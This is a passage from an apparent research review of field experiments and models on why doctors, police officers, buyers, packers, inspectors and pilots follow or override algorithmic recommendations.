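Doctors in many hospitals override most of the drug alerts they see. In the studies that Poly and colleagues gathered, the share of drug-interaction overrides that reviewers judged appropriate varied greatly. Even a high approval rate is weak evidence of good judgement, and Angelova and colleagues' comparison of judges' overrides with random ones helps explain why.

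Suppose a hospital's software issues 1,000 alerts, of which 100 matter. A doctor with severe alert fatigue overrides 900 without reading them. On average, 810 of those alerts will be unimportant, so reviewers will judge 90% of the overrides appropriate. A second doctor reads the alerts and also overrides 900, but 880 of those are unimportant, so reviewers will judge about 98% of the overrides appropriate.

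| | Doctor who does not read | Doctor who reads |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 900 | 900 |
| Overrides judged appropriate | 90% | 98% |
| Important alerts overridden, out of 100 | 90 | 20 |

The two doctors' approval rates look similar, but one dismisses 90 of the 100 important alerts and the other dismisses only 20. When most alerts are unimportant, the share of appropriate overrides mainly measures the quality of the alerts. A hospital that wants to detect alert fatigue should compare how often doctors override important and unimportant alerts. If the two rates are the same, doctors are not distinguishing important alerts from unimportant ones.

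This still relies on reviewers to decide which alerts matter. A hospital could avoid that by silencing a random selection of low-priority alerts and comparing patient outcomes, much as Penda hid its tool's output from half of its clinicians. Few ethics committees would allow this for alerts about serious dangers.

Studies of treatment guidelines give mixed evidence on whether departures from them are mistakes. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who studied treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Angelova and colleagues also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives, when they are the patients, follow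 guidelines on medicines less often than other people do. People with medical knowledge may have good reasons to depart from a guideline when their own health is at stake.

### Admissions officers and two rival scores

An experiment can show whether a score influences admissions decisions, even though no later outcome could settle whether the officer or the model was right. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran one at a highly selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Two models used the university's past decisions to score all 19,545 applications from 1 to 10 on how likely the applicant was to be admitted. The models were about equally accurate and differed only in the years of data used to train them, yet they gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. For each application, admissions officers saw the score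 from one model, chosen at random.

Deliberately showing officers a score known to be too low would harm an applicant. This design avoids that ethical problem because nobody knew beforehand which score was better.

Among applicants whose scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance, but a modest effect is also possible, because the confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points. At such low admission rates, a gain of 1.1 points would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

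Lee and colleagues also checked whether larger gaps between the two scores had larger effects. In the half of the breakdown that covers applicants whom the first model scored higher, the published effects have the wrong sign, as the admission rates printed beside them show. Correcting the signs and combining both halves gives a gain of 2.4 points for applicants whose scores were three steps apart, but a loss of 4.3 points for those with scores five steps apart. If the score influenced officers, they should have responded more to a wider gap, but the five-step result rests on only about a dozen admissions. The breakdown doesn't show a clear effect, but it is weaker evidence against one than the paper's summary suggests.

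The university admitted far more applicants with high scores than with low ones, probably because the officers and the models saw the same strengths in the same applications. The ordinary admissions records alone would have suggested instead that the officers relied heavily on the scores.

The experiment cannot show that officers were wrong to give the scores little weight. The university offered them as a rough guide to which files deserved early attention, and an officer could use a score that way without letting it affect the final decision. All the officers had scores, so the experiment compares one score with another and does not measure what having a score adds. Two equally good models often disagreed about the same person, so officers had reason not to take small differences in scores seriously.

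### Car-parts buyers whose vetoes a retailer ignored at random

Unlike a court, a retailer can carry out a decision in one place and the opposite decision in another. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such an experiment at an American car parts retailer. Software flagged underperforming parts for removal from the shelves of particular stores, and the company's buyers could veto the removals.

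George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a 12-month trial at a retailer, covering more than 30,000 products. Buyers vetoed more than half of the software's choices. The retailer honoured their vetoes in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random, so the researchers could observe what happened with and without the same veto, rather than asking experts or extrapolating from other decisions.

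The buyers' vetoes reduced profits by 5.77% overall, although they raised profits on new products by more than 23%. The overall effect was negative because most of the parts were established or declining, and the software did better on those.

The software had no sales history for a new part, but buyers could ask suppliers about it. During a car's warranty period, owners usually go to a dealer for repairs, and the dealer orders parts straight from the manufacturer. Suppliers therefore learn which parts are failing before independent shops do. In interviews, buyers said they often discussed these failures with suppliers. For a part that had been on sale for ten years, the stores' own records already contained most of what a supplier could tell them.

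The average loss of 5.77% combines many bad vetoes with a few very good ones. If the retailer had looked only at the average, it might have abolished all vetoes and lost the gains on new parts.

### Warehouse packers who chose a larger box

Some overrides happen more because a recommendation is hard to carry out than because the operator disagrees with it. At the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, software tells packers which box to use and in what order to pack the items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that doing so took extra time.

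Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons packers depart from the software's instructions. In an information deviation, the packer finds a better solution using information the software lacks, such as that a soft item will squash into a smaller box. In a complexity deviation, the packer cannot or will not follow the instructions exactly, perhaps because everything fits only if each item goes in at a particular angle. In both cases, the log may show the same change from the prescribed box to a different one.

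They then trained a model to predict when packers would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, this cut the rate of switching from 29.5% to 23.8% for the packages the model picked out, and packing time by 4.5%. The original instructions for some of those packages may have been optimal in theory, but they were not the best for a person in a hurry. Overriding a recommendation is hardly a mistake if the operator cannot carry it out in the time available. Most of the switching continued, though, so either the new instructions were still awkward or packers had other reasons to switch.

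### Restaurant inspectors with their own lists

*How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in early 2016 in which Boston tested two algorithms for choosing which restaurants to inspect. Every two weeks, each inspector ranked the restaurants in their area by how urgently they needed a visit, then received a list that mixed the top 15 from that ranking with the top 15 from each algorithm. One algorithm only averaged the violations found in past inspections, while the other also used customer reviews and other data from Yelp.

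Violations counted for one, two or five points, depending on how serious they were. The restaurants inspectors chose averaged 8.2 points, compared with 12.2 for the simple algorithm and 12.7 for the sophisticated one, so getting inspectors to use the simple algorithm would have helped far more than improving it. Yet inspectors visited 61% of the top restaurants on their own lists and only 31% or 32% of those on the algorithms' lists.

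The reported gap in performance may be somewhat too large, because the researchers have results only for restaurants that inspectors chose to visit. An inspector who went to a third of the algorithms' picks may have chosen the ones with a bad reputation, which would make the algorithms look better than they were. Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors only slightly favoured restaurants near the top of the algorithms' lists, but inspectors could still have chosen restaurants based on what they knew about particular kitchens.

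The inspectors also didn't necessarily dislike algorithms, since the combined list was in random order and the city presented it simply as a new way of doing inspections. They may have gone to the restaurants they had just named because they already had reasons to go there. Some of those reasons were legitimate, since the department encourages inspectors to group nearby visits and wants every restaurant inspected twice a year.

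*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study, concludes that inspectors overrode the lists partly to serve other goals, but without improving outcomes. Some inspection departments worry about singling out restaurants that serve ethnic cuisine, a concern that deserves more weight than a count of violations gives it. The algorithms sent inspectors to these restaurants more often than the inspectors' own rankings did. An override made to avoid this would count as a loss in the data even if the city approved of it.

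### When overrides add value

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain let merchants change the demand forecast that the stocking software used to calculate how much to stock. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that this raised profits by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software. In the earlier experiment, buyers had overruled the software's final decision and lost money. Changing an input lets a merchant add information, such as a supplier's tip about demand, while the software still does the calculation. That may explain the better result, but the two experiments involved different tasks, which could also have affected the results.

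The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues sets out when such adjustments make a forecast more accurate. Call the software's error ε and the merchant's adjustment η. The variance of the error after the adjustment is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The adjustment always adds its own variance, var(η), because people are inconsistent. It reduces the total variance only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η), which means the merchant must have a strong enough tendency to adjust downwards when the forecast is too high and upwards when it is too low. In the experiment, the adjustments added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770.

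A small example shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose a forecast is always wrong by 10 units, too high half the time and too low the other half. A merchant who changes it by 10 units either corrects it perfectly or doubles the error to 20. The squared error is 100 if the forecast is left alone, 0 after a change in the right direction, and 400 after a change in the wrong one. The merchant therefore has to choose the right direction more than 75% of the time to lower the average squared error. With changes of 5 units, the merchant has to be right more than 62.5% of the time. A person with real private information can still make decisions worse by adjusting too far, or by also making changes when they have no such information.

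In the experiment, merchants' adjustments cut the average squared error of the forecasts by about 60% for new products, where the software had little information, but left it practically unchanged for established ones. The top-earning tenth of products accounted for 66% of the total financial gain from the adjustments and the next tenth for another 31%, while the adjustments slightly reduced profits for some low earners. Merchants nevertheless changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, regardless of how much those products earned. They could have kept nearly all of the financial gain by reviewing only the top-earning fifth.

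Whether an override helps also depends on its direction. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually helped, while upward ones were more likely to do harm. Perhaps planners cut a forecast sharply only when they have concrete news, such as a lost customer, but raise it out of hope or to please the sales team. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, fits that explanation. Managers there improved forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, and made them worse when under pressure from others or given the wrong incentives.

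Operators can also help by noticing when the software is wrong. Lee and colleagues cite research by De-Arteaga and colleagues on staff who use a risk score to screen calls to a child welfare hotline. Staff were less likely to follow the displayed score when it had been miscalculated, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could do this because they had heard the call and had their own idea of how serious the case was. An operator who sees only the software's output can't check it this way.

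## What police officers, pilots and other operators say about the advice

Override logs seldom record why an operator rejected a recommendation, so researchers have to ask operators or watch them at work. Researchers in Philadelphia did both during a trial of software that predicted where crimes would happen.

### Telling officers about a place and sending them there

In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. Software called HunchLab divided the city into squares 500 feet across. For each eight-hour shift, it picked the three squares in every district where crime seemed most likely.

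| Arm | How officers used the predictions | Effect on property crime |
|---|---|---|
| Control | They never saw them | – |
| Awareness | They heard about the squares at roll call and went there when they could | None detected |
| Marked car | As in the awareness arm, but one marked car also patrolled only the squares | 31% lower |
| Unmarked car | As in the awareness arm, but one unmarked car also patrolled only the squares | None detected |

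The trial covered property crime in the summer of 2015 and, after a new random assignment, violent crime the following winter. No arm of the trial reduced violent crime.

Only the awareness officers were free to ignore the recommendation. Crews in the dedicated cars were ordered to follow it, and they had time to do so because they did not have to answer ordinary calls. The unmarked cars made no detectable difference even though their crews had the same orders, so if the marked cars did prevent crime, it was probably because offenders could see them, not simply because their crews were under orders. The awareness officers may have stayed away from the squares or gone there too briefly to deter anyone. Researchers rode only with the dedicated cars, and only those crews had to keep daily logs, so neither source shows how often the awareness officers went.

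The 31% reduction is also uncertain. Ratcliffe's web summary, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, puts it at three crimes per district over three months and warns against firm conclusions. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, reports a statistically significant fall in property crime, but also significant rises in violent crime in the awareness and marked-car districts. It rates the experiment as ineffective. With so few crimes in such small areas, some of these differences may be due to chance.

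The small numbers also help explain what officers thought of the predictions. If three crimes were 31% of the total, about ten would have happened in and around a district's squares over roughly 90 shifts. Even if patrol cars deterred no crime, a crew could expect a property crime there only about once every nine shifts.

### What officers said in the car

In *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher (2019) analysed the field notes of eight researchers who rode along on about 100 shifts. They knew of no case in which a crew had come across a predicted crime in progress.

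Many officers thought the software was simply wrong. Two of them described a homicide a block outside one of their squares, after which the software had not moved the square. They expected further shootings nearby, and research on retaliation supports them. The same officers complained that similar squares had come up three nights in a row although nothing had happened there. (The researchers did not check this against the software's output.)

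Some of this criticism was fair, because the researchers had made the software less accurate for the experiment. It had to choose three squares in every district, even quiet ones, and it included a small random element so that the same squares would not come up every day. Other complaints are harder to judge. HunchLab could use data on crimes from the previous 3, 7 and 14 days, so it may not have ignored the homicide. The files that would show how much this data affected its predictions were no longer available after the software changed owners. Officers who patrolled a square all evening and saw no crime also couldn't tell whether the prediction was wrong or their patrol had prevented a crime.

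Officers also felt that the software did not account for what they knew. One told a researcher to ask street officers where the squares should go, because "they know where crime is". Yet the department had long accepted crime maps based on the same data. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that the maps were acceptable because officers could interpret them for themselves. The maps also did not require anyone to spend a shift in three small squares.

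Some of the angriest complaints were about resources, not the accuracy of the forecasts. The department received no extra cars for the trial, so every dedicated crew left its colleagues with more calls to answer. One crew swore about the project each time they heard another call on the radio that they could not take. Officers also worried about colleagues who might need help in a dangerous situation. They were allowed to back up a colleague who asked for assistance, but not everyone understood this early in the trial. A supervisor who was struggling to find a car for the squares said that senior officers had promised cars and overtime that never arrived.

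Some officers did like the work. One officer with years of experience in her district was surprised to find herself on streets she had never patrolled. Others liked having time to talk to residents, who sometimes told them about recent crimes.

These notes are weaker evidence about the adoption gap than they seem, because they come from crews whose job was to patrol the squares whether they believed in them or not. Officers in the awareness districts were free to ignore the predictions, but nobody rode along with them. They may have had the same objections, but the notes cannot show whether those objections kept anyone away from a square.

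### A warrant list that officers rarely used

*A field-experiment testing the impact of a warrant service prioritization strategy* (Taniguchi, Aagaard and colleagues, 2023) tested a website called WOMBAT that patrol officers in Greensboro, North Carolina, could choose whether to use. The site mapped people with outstanding arrest warrants and scored each person's risk of being arrested for a violent crime. It hid a randomly chosen half of those people from officers. The main analysis covers two districts with 180 officers, from March to July 2019.

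Officers did not serve the listed warrants more often or faster than the hidden ones, and the people they arrested from the list did not have significantly higher risk scores. The trial could have missed a small effect, but officers logged little use of the tool.

Officers served about as many warrants during the trial as before it, but about 33% faster. Taniguchi and colleagues suggest that officers may have used the dates on the website to go after newer warrants. If so, they should have served the listed warrants faster than the hidden ones, and they did not. Senior officers also sent emails urging everyone to serve warrants, which could have sped up service of listed and hidden warrants equally, although the emails did not detectably raise the number served.

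The researchers then spoke to nine members of the department, including separate groups of officers who had and had not used WOMBAT. Officers said they had no time and warrants were not a priority. The department had disbanded its warrant squad about two years before, and commanders wanted officers to spend their free time in hot spots, small areas with a lot of crime. Serving a warrant usually took two officers, and WOMBAT was one more system to check. Some officers doubted the website because warrants they knew about were missing from it. The experiment had probably hidden at least some of those warrants, so this reason for distrust might disappear if the department adopted the tool permanently.

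One officer said that 95% of attempts to serve a warrant failed, which would mean an average of 20 attempts per arrest. Of the attempts logged in WOMBAT, 81% failed, or about five attempts per arrest. Neither figure is fully reliable, because officers may remember their wasted trips best and may be more likely to log their successes. But even five trips by two officers take up a good part of a shift.

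Officers also could not carry out many of the recommendations. Of the 81 notes they filed, 39 were about a bad address and 36 were about getting no answer or being unable to find the person. Even a list that correctly identifies the most dangerous people in a district may be of little use to an officer with the wrong addresses.

### Commanders whose requests went unfulfilled

A trial in Dallas shows that asking only the person who receives the information can be misleading. According to CrimeSolutions, researchers put trackers in 873 police vehicles and sent commanders weekly reports on where their officers had been. The reports covered a random half of the city's 232 beats, or patrol areas. They contained no recommendations but let commanders see which places were getting too little attention.

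Commanders responded by requesting more patrol in certain beats, but officers did not spend detectably more time there, and crime did not detectably fall. A commander could truthfully have told an interviewer that the reports had changed their decisions, but the effect was lost when other people had to carry those decisions out.

In the hot spots, by contrast, commanders did not request more patrol, yet crime was 20% lower than in the comparison hot spots. More patrol could explain this, but the CrimeSolutions profile contains contradictory statements about whether patrol in the hot spots rose significantly.

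### Predictions that were not worth following

The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, paid $20,500 for a year of crime predictions from PredPol (later renamed Geolitica), but told reporters they had never used the predictions to direct patrols. Captain David Guarino said, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." According to The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes*, police vehicles visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations between February and December 2018. Officials said those visits were coincidences, since officers regularly drive all over a small city. A log that counted every visit as acceptance would have shown an acceptance rate of 0.5% when the true rate may have been zero.

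The predictions here were poor, so such a low rate is less alarming than it would be in most of this report's other cases. The Markup checked 23,631 predictions for places that police had not visited against later crime reports. Fewer than 100 of them, or fewer than one in 230, matched a reported crime of the predicted type during the predicted shift. For burglary, the success rate was 0.1%.

The success rate could never have been high, because the software made about 80 predictions a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes in one day during that period. Even if every crime on the worst day had happened in a different predicted location, nearly three quarters of that day's predictions would have been wrong. Many crimes go unreported, but doubling the number of matches would still leave the rate below 1%. The success rate alone cannot show whether the predictions were better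 than picking places at random, but they were not good enough to justify sending a patrol car, so ignoring them was not an adoption gap.

Sergeant Larry Brown, a former officer, gave a different account. The company's website quoted him as saying that he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted locations and that one robbery had happened ten feet from a predicted location. Guarino did not know of the robbery. Brown retired in 2018 and may have been describing an earlier period. Both accounts may also be biased, since the company used Brown's as advertising and Guarino's department had dropped the product. The vehicle records for 2018 fit Guarino's account much better.

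Ana Lalley, the police chief in Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that officers doubted the same company's method and believed they could make similar predictions from experience. If they were right, following the software would have changed little even where it was accurate, because they already knew what it predicted.

### Pilots who decided first

When pilots cannot land at the planned airport, they must decide where to divert. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, watched 32 professional pilots make three such decisions in a flight simulator while thinking aloud. All of them had a table showing the weather, runways and fuel for each nearby airport. Eight pilots had only the table, and another eight also got up to three recommended airports when an emergency began. For a third group, the software instead highlighted possible problems at nearby airports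 throughout the flight, and a fourth group got both highlights and recommendations. The recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring formula rather than machine learning.

Some pilots deliberately ignored the recommendations until they had chosen an airport, then checked whether the software recommended the same one. Others disagreed with the recommendation and edited the software's criteria to see whether it would recommend the airport they preferred. Those who succeeded took the new recommendation as confirmation, although they had produced it themselves. One pilot could not get the preferred recommendation and reconsidered the decision, so the advice was arguably most useful to that pilot.

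A log would record many of these decisions as accepted recommendations. In one scenario, a passenger has a heart attack on a flight from Tenerife to Munich, far out over the sea, and the software recommends Casablanca. All 16 pilots who saw the recommendation chose Casablanca, but 15 of the 16 who didn't see it chose Casablanca too, so the recommendation can hardly have made much difference.

The same scenario shows that pilots may not choose what they say they prefer. Before the study, Zhang and colleagues discussed the case with four other pilots, who said they would fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife because they preferred to stay in Europe. Fourteen of the 32 pilots in the simulator also said they would generally prefer Faro. Yet 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, because it was about ten minutes closer and a patient was in danger.

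In another scenario, Hamburg airport closes because of a power cut. The software recommends Hanover, a seemingly sensible choice, without accounting for the many other Hamburg flights that would also divert there. Six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had only the table. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (one-sided P = 0.02) and shows over-reliance on the recommendations.

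Ignoring the recommendations at first seems to have protected some pilots from this mistake. Of the eight pilots who had only recommendations, five started with the airports the software suggested, and all five chose Hanover without considering the traffic. Two of the three who first ignored the suggestions considered the traffic. But the pilots chose how to use the software, so those two may have been more careful to begin with. Three people are also too few to show that deciding first is safer.

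In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the most useful feature was having so much information in one place. Seventeen of the 32 found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. One pilot who had used only the table thought double-checking the software's choice might take "ages". All the pilots accepted the coloured highlights, which seemed less patronising.

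The pilots were comfortable with the highlights, but the highlights may have misled some of them. Four of the eight pilots who had highlights but no recommendations also chose Hanover without considering the traffic. Some said the slightly wet runways at other airports did not matter, but still found it hard to ignore the software's red marks. The difference between these pilots and those who had only the table could be due to chance. Even so, the pilots' opinion of a feature was a poor guide to whether it might mislead them.

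The simulator left out much of the real job. No passengers were at risk, and each pilot worked alone, whereas airliners have two pilots who check each other's reasoning.

### Reasons and causes

Interviews are good for finding causes that nobody thought to measure. Researchers could not have learned from an activity log that Philadelphia crews misunderstood the rule about helping colleagues, or that Greensboro officers distrusted a list because it was missing warrants. Interviews can also establish that an obstacle existed, especially if someone can check it. Examples include the ocean-track features that dispatchers lacked in the airline trial and the slow network that clinicians described in Kenya.

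It is much harder to learn from an interview how much an obstacle matters. Suppose 80% of the officers who ignore a warrant list say they are too busy, and so do 80% of the officers who use it. Workload then cannot explain why one group uses the list and the other does not, though it may still reduce use in both. Greensboro's researchers spoke to users and non-users separately, but nine people in total were too few to make this comparison reliably.

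To test whether lack of time is the main obstacle to serving the listed warrants, a department could give a random half of its patrol squads two hours a week free of calls. If those squads served no more of the warrants than the others, lack of time was not the main obstacle, even if officers had said it was.

People may also give the reason that is easiest to say. An officer may rather tell a researcher about a heavy workload than admit to not caring about warrants, particularly in Greensboro, where a member of the command staff had asked people to take part. Officers in Philadelphia were blunter, but having a researcher in the back seat may still have affected what they said.

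### The AI adoption sheet

Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues looked for reasons that recur across professions. They turned their 16 interviews into an "AI adoption sheet", a list of questions for people who develop or introduce a tool, grouped under four factors:

- the decision-maker's background, including professional experience and personal biases
- what the decision-maker believes about the tool's flaws, abilities and trustworthiness
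- the consequences for the decision-maker, such as legal liability or a change in workload
- what the decision-maker expects the tool to do to others, namely the organisation and the people whom the decisions affect.

Most of what the Philadelphia officers said fits the first three factors. Their worry about leaving colleagues without help fits less well, because the fourth factor covers employers and the people affected by decisions but does not mention fellow workers. The list is based on medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, so it may understate how much helping colleagues matters to police officers.

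Yu and colleagues use the sheet to explain why professions differ in their use of AI. Journalists, lawyers and public-sector staff used AI to search and analyse large collections of documents, while doctors seldom used it to go through patients' histories. Lawyers trusted their own reading of a case and feared missing evidence or breaching a client's confidentiality, but they believed that AI worked well for research and could make their services cheaper. Doctors had similar confidence in their own judgement and similar worries about liability, but they also doubted that the tools added anything.

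This makes the difference understandable in hindsight, but it would have been hard to predict, because lawyers had two factors in favour and two against, and the sheet gives no weights for them. The interviews could not supply those weights. Only two of the 16 people interviewed worked in law, and five were mainly researchers, some of whom were describing what practitioners did. Everyone interviewed had used AI tools or worked closely with people who had, so the sample probably left out many of the people who avoid AI altogether. The interviews ended in October 2024, and hospitals such as UCLA's have since given clinicians AI summaries of patients' charts.

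Yu and colleagues leave it to later research to test whether the sheet is useful. A hospital or police department could, for example, fill it in before introducing a tool, write down the take rate it expects, and compare that with the logs a few months later.

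## Workload, reward and blame

Dispatchers, clinicians and patrol officers all said they were too busy to use the software's recommendations. But busy people still make time for some things, and they may ignore a recommendation because using it brings them no reward or risks blame. A simple model separates these causes.

### When a recommendation is worth checking

An operator usually has to examine a plan before knowing whether it is usable. It makes sense to do so only if

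p(b − d) > c

Here p is the chance that the plan proves usable, b is the operator's own gain from using it, d is the extra blame the operator expects for using it, and c is the effort of checking it. The operator spends c on every check but gets b − d only if the plan is usable. When the organisation decides what to examine, b is the organisation's gain instead of the operator's.

A contrail plan that avoided 10 tonnes of warming was worth $500, before the cost of any extra fuel, to anyone who accepted the airline trial's price of $50 a tonne, but it may have been worth nothing to the dispatcher. If b is zero, the left side of the inequality is at most zero, so no plan is worth checking, even one that is certain to be usable and takes only a minute to check.

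The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose checking a plan costs a dispatcher $5 worth of time on a quiet shift and $40 on a busy one, when other flights are waiting. Suppose also that half of the contrail plans are usable on most routes, but only a tenth are usable near the preferred ocean tracks, where the software made them awkward to handle. Dividing the cost of checking, c, by the share of usable plans, p, gives the gain a dispatcher would need from a usable plan, after subtracting blame, to justify checking.

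| Situation | Chance the plan is usable | Cost of checking | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet shift, away from the tracks | 50% | $5 | $10 |
| Quiet shift, near the tracks | 10% | $5 | $50 |
| Busy shift, away from the tracks | 50% | $40 | $80 |
| Busy shift, near the tracks | 10% | $40 | $400 |

Someone who values the plan at $500 would want it checked in all four situations. A dispatcher who gets $20 worth of satisfaction from helping the climate would check it only on a quiet shift away from the tracks. If that dispatcher also expects awkward questions after a rough flight, and values avoiding them at $15, checking the plan is never worthwhile.

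Part of c is also a loss to the airline, because a dispatcher who studies one flight is neglecting another. A busy dispatcher who skips a contrail plan may therefore be doing what the airline would want. The dispatcher's personal embarrassment, however, does not harm the airline.

The take rate alone cannot show which term matters most. Dispatchers released 15.4% of the contrail plans. If half the plans were usable and dispatchers released every usable plan they examined, they must have examined about 31% of all plans. If only a fifth were usable, they must have examined 77%. The same take rate could therefore result from dispatchers rarely examining plans or from few plans being usable, so each term needs its own evidence.

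### When the recommendation protects the operator

A dispatcher who releases the ordinary plan probably won't have to explain it. In other jobs, people can avoid having to explain their choice by following the recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge who expects extra blame for a wrong decision that went against the software's advice.

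Suppose, again with invented numbers, that jailing a harmless defendant does 1 unit of damage, and releasing one who goes on to offend does 4. A judge who cares only about the damage should release anyone whose risk of offending is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. Now suppose the software recommends jail, and the judge expects 5 units of blame if a defendant released against that advice offends. The cut-off falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. Defendants with a risk between 10% and 20% now stay in jail, even though the judge has taken the software's information into account and thinks they should go free.

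Following the recommendation reduces the judge's expected blame, so d is negative and the judge complies too often. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation makes decisions worse than no recommendation, because operators stop acting on what only they know. They suggest that software should sometimes withhold its recommendation when it is unsure.

Their examples of blame are plausible. A doctor sued for malpractice has to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, which is easier if the software recommended that treatment. They also expect blame to be lopsided. If a judge jails someone harmless, nobody finds out, so it should be easier for the judge to reject a recommendation to release than a recommendation to jail.

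Override rates in the mid-Atlantic city described earlier do not fit that expectation, because judges there rejected recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release. But those judges may have been more lenient than the software, and they might have rejected even more recommendations to detain if they had no fear of blame. Albright's finding that lenient recommendations made bail judges more lenient in marginal cases fits the theory better, though those judges may merely have learned something from the recommendations.

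Even perfect records of decisions could not prove that blame was the cause. McLaughlin and Spiess show that ordinary loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, leads to the same choices. If the judge treats the recommended option as the starting point and weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, the cut-off in the example falls to 11% even with no threat of blame from a supervisor or a newspaper.

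The effect of a penalty also depends on what triggers it. A judge who expects blame only after a bad outcome can still safely release someone who is certain to be harmless. But if the judge is penalized for every departure from the advice, for example with an hour of paperwork, the judge may follow advice that is plainly wrong. In the example, a judge who minds the paperwork more than the damage from jailing a harmless person jails every defendant recommended for jail.

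### What an organisation loses by taking the decision away

If dispatchers gain nothing from contrail plans, the airline could let the software choose. But Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) point out in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that people search less carefully for a good option when someone or something else will usually make the choice.

In their model, an operator and an AI both look for the best option. The AI succeeds with a fixed probability E, while the operator's chance of success depends on effort. Whoever has authority picks their own favourite if they find it and otherwise accepts the other's suggestion. In the simplest version, the operator's chance of success is 1 − E if the AI decides and 1 − βE if the operator decides, where β is the operator's benefit from the AI's favourite option as a share of the benefit from their own. Effort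 helps an operator without authority only when the AI fails, but an operator with authority can also use it to replace the AI's choice with a preferred one.

Suppose the AI succeeds 60% of the time and β is one half. The AI's recommended option is worth 1 to the organisation, and the operator's preferred option is worth 0.9.

- If the operator decides, the operator succeeds 70% of the time, and the organisation gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81.
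- If the AI decides, the operator succeeds only 40% of the time, and the organisation gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.74.

The organisation should leave the decision with the operator, even though it prefers the AI's choices. If the operator's favourite were worth only 0.6 to the organisation, the AI should decide. (A formula in the working paper implies that the AI should always decide when effort has this cost, but the formula has the ratio of the two effort levels upside down.)

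With no AI, this operator would search hard enough to succeed every time, and the organisation would get 0.9. This result depends on a convenient assumption about how burdensome effort is, and few real operators are so diligent. Still, it illustrates why Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes do better with a less reliable AI, or with none. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices operators dislike so much that they work harder to avoid needing it.

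All of this is theory, without data. Applied to the airline, it suggests that having dispatchers who study the weather for themselves may mean accepting that some contrail plans go unused. How many depends on how much less carefully dispatchers would study the weather if the software decided, which nobody measured in the trial.

### More work, more use of advice

Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, tested the effect of workload in a laboratory. Participants saw how a simulated customer had rated four jokes, then chose one of eight others to recommend. They were paid for both the customer's rating and the speed of service. For example, they earned 16 cents if a customer waited 23.5 seconds and rated the joke 6.5 out of 10. At high load, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average. Some participants had a good algorithm, some had a worse one and some had none.

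The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* describes a study of roughly 400 people and reports that participants were reluctant to use an algorithm's advice to make fast decisions. They used the advice more when the workload was high and when the algorithm was good. They served customers faster than people without an algorithm only when both were true. Participants with the worse algorithm made slightly poorer recommendations than those with none.

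In the hospital logs, by contrast, Rambam's doctors opened the decision aid less as a shift went on. Dispatchers also said they released fewer contrail plans when they were busy. Hours on shift are only a rough measure of workload, but the opposite trends still need explaining.

The most likely explanation is that the advice saved work in the laboratory and added work elsewhere. With one click, participants could see the algorithm's joke and select it for submission, without reading the ratings. A doctor has to open the tool, read the output, compare it with the patient and still make the decision. Time matters more on a busy shift, so a tool that saves time becomes more attractive and one that takes time becomes less attractive.

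This explanation is an inference, because Snyder and colleagues did not vary how many steps it took to use the advice. Learning may also have played a part. *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), an earlier version of the work, attributes the growing effect of load over time to experience, since busier participants had more chances to see how good the algorithm was. High load would then have raised p as well as changing c. A person who clicks without reading has also accepted the advice without examining it, which hardly matters for a joke but would be over-reliance for a flight plan.

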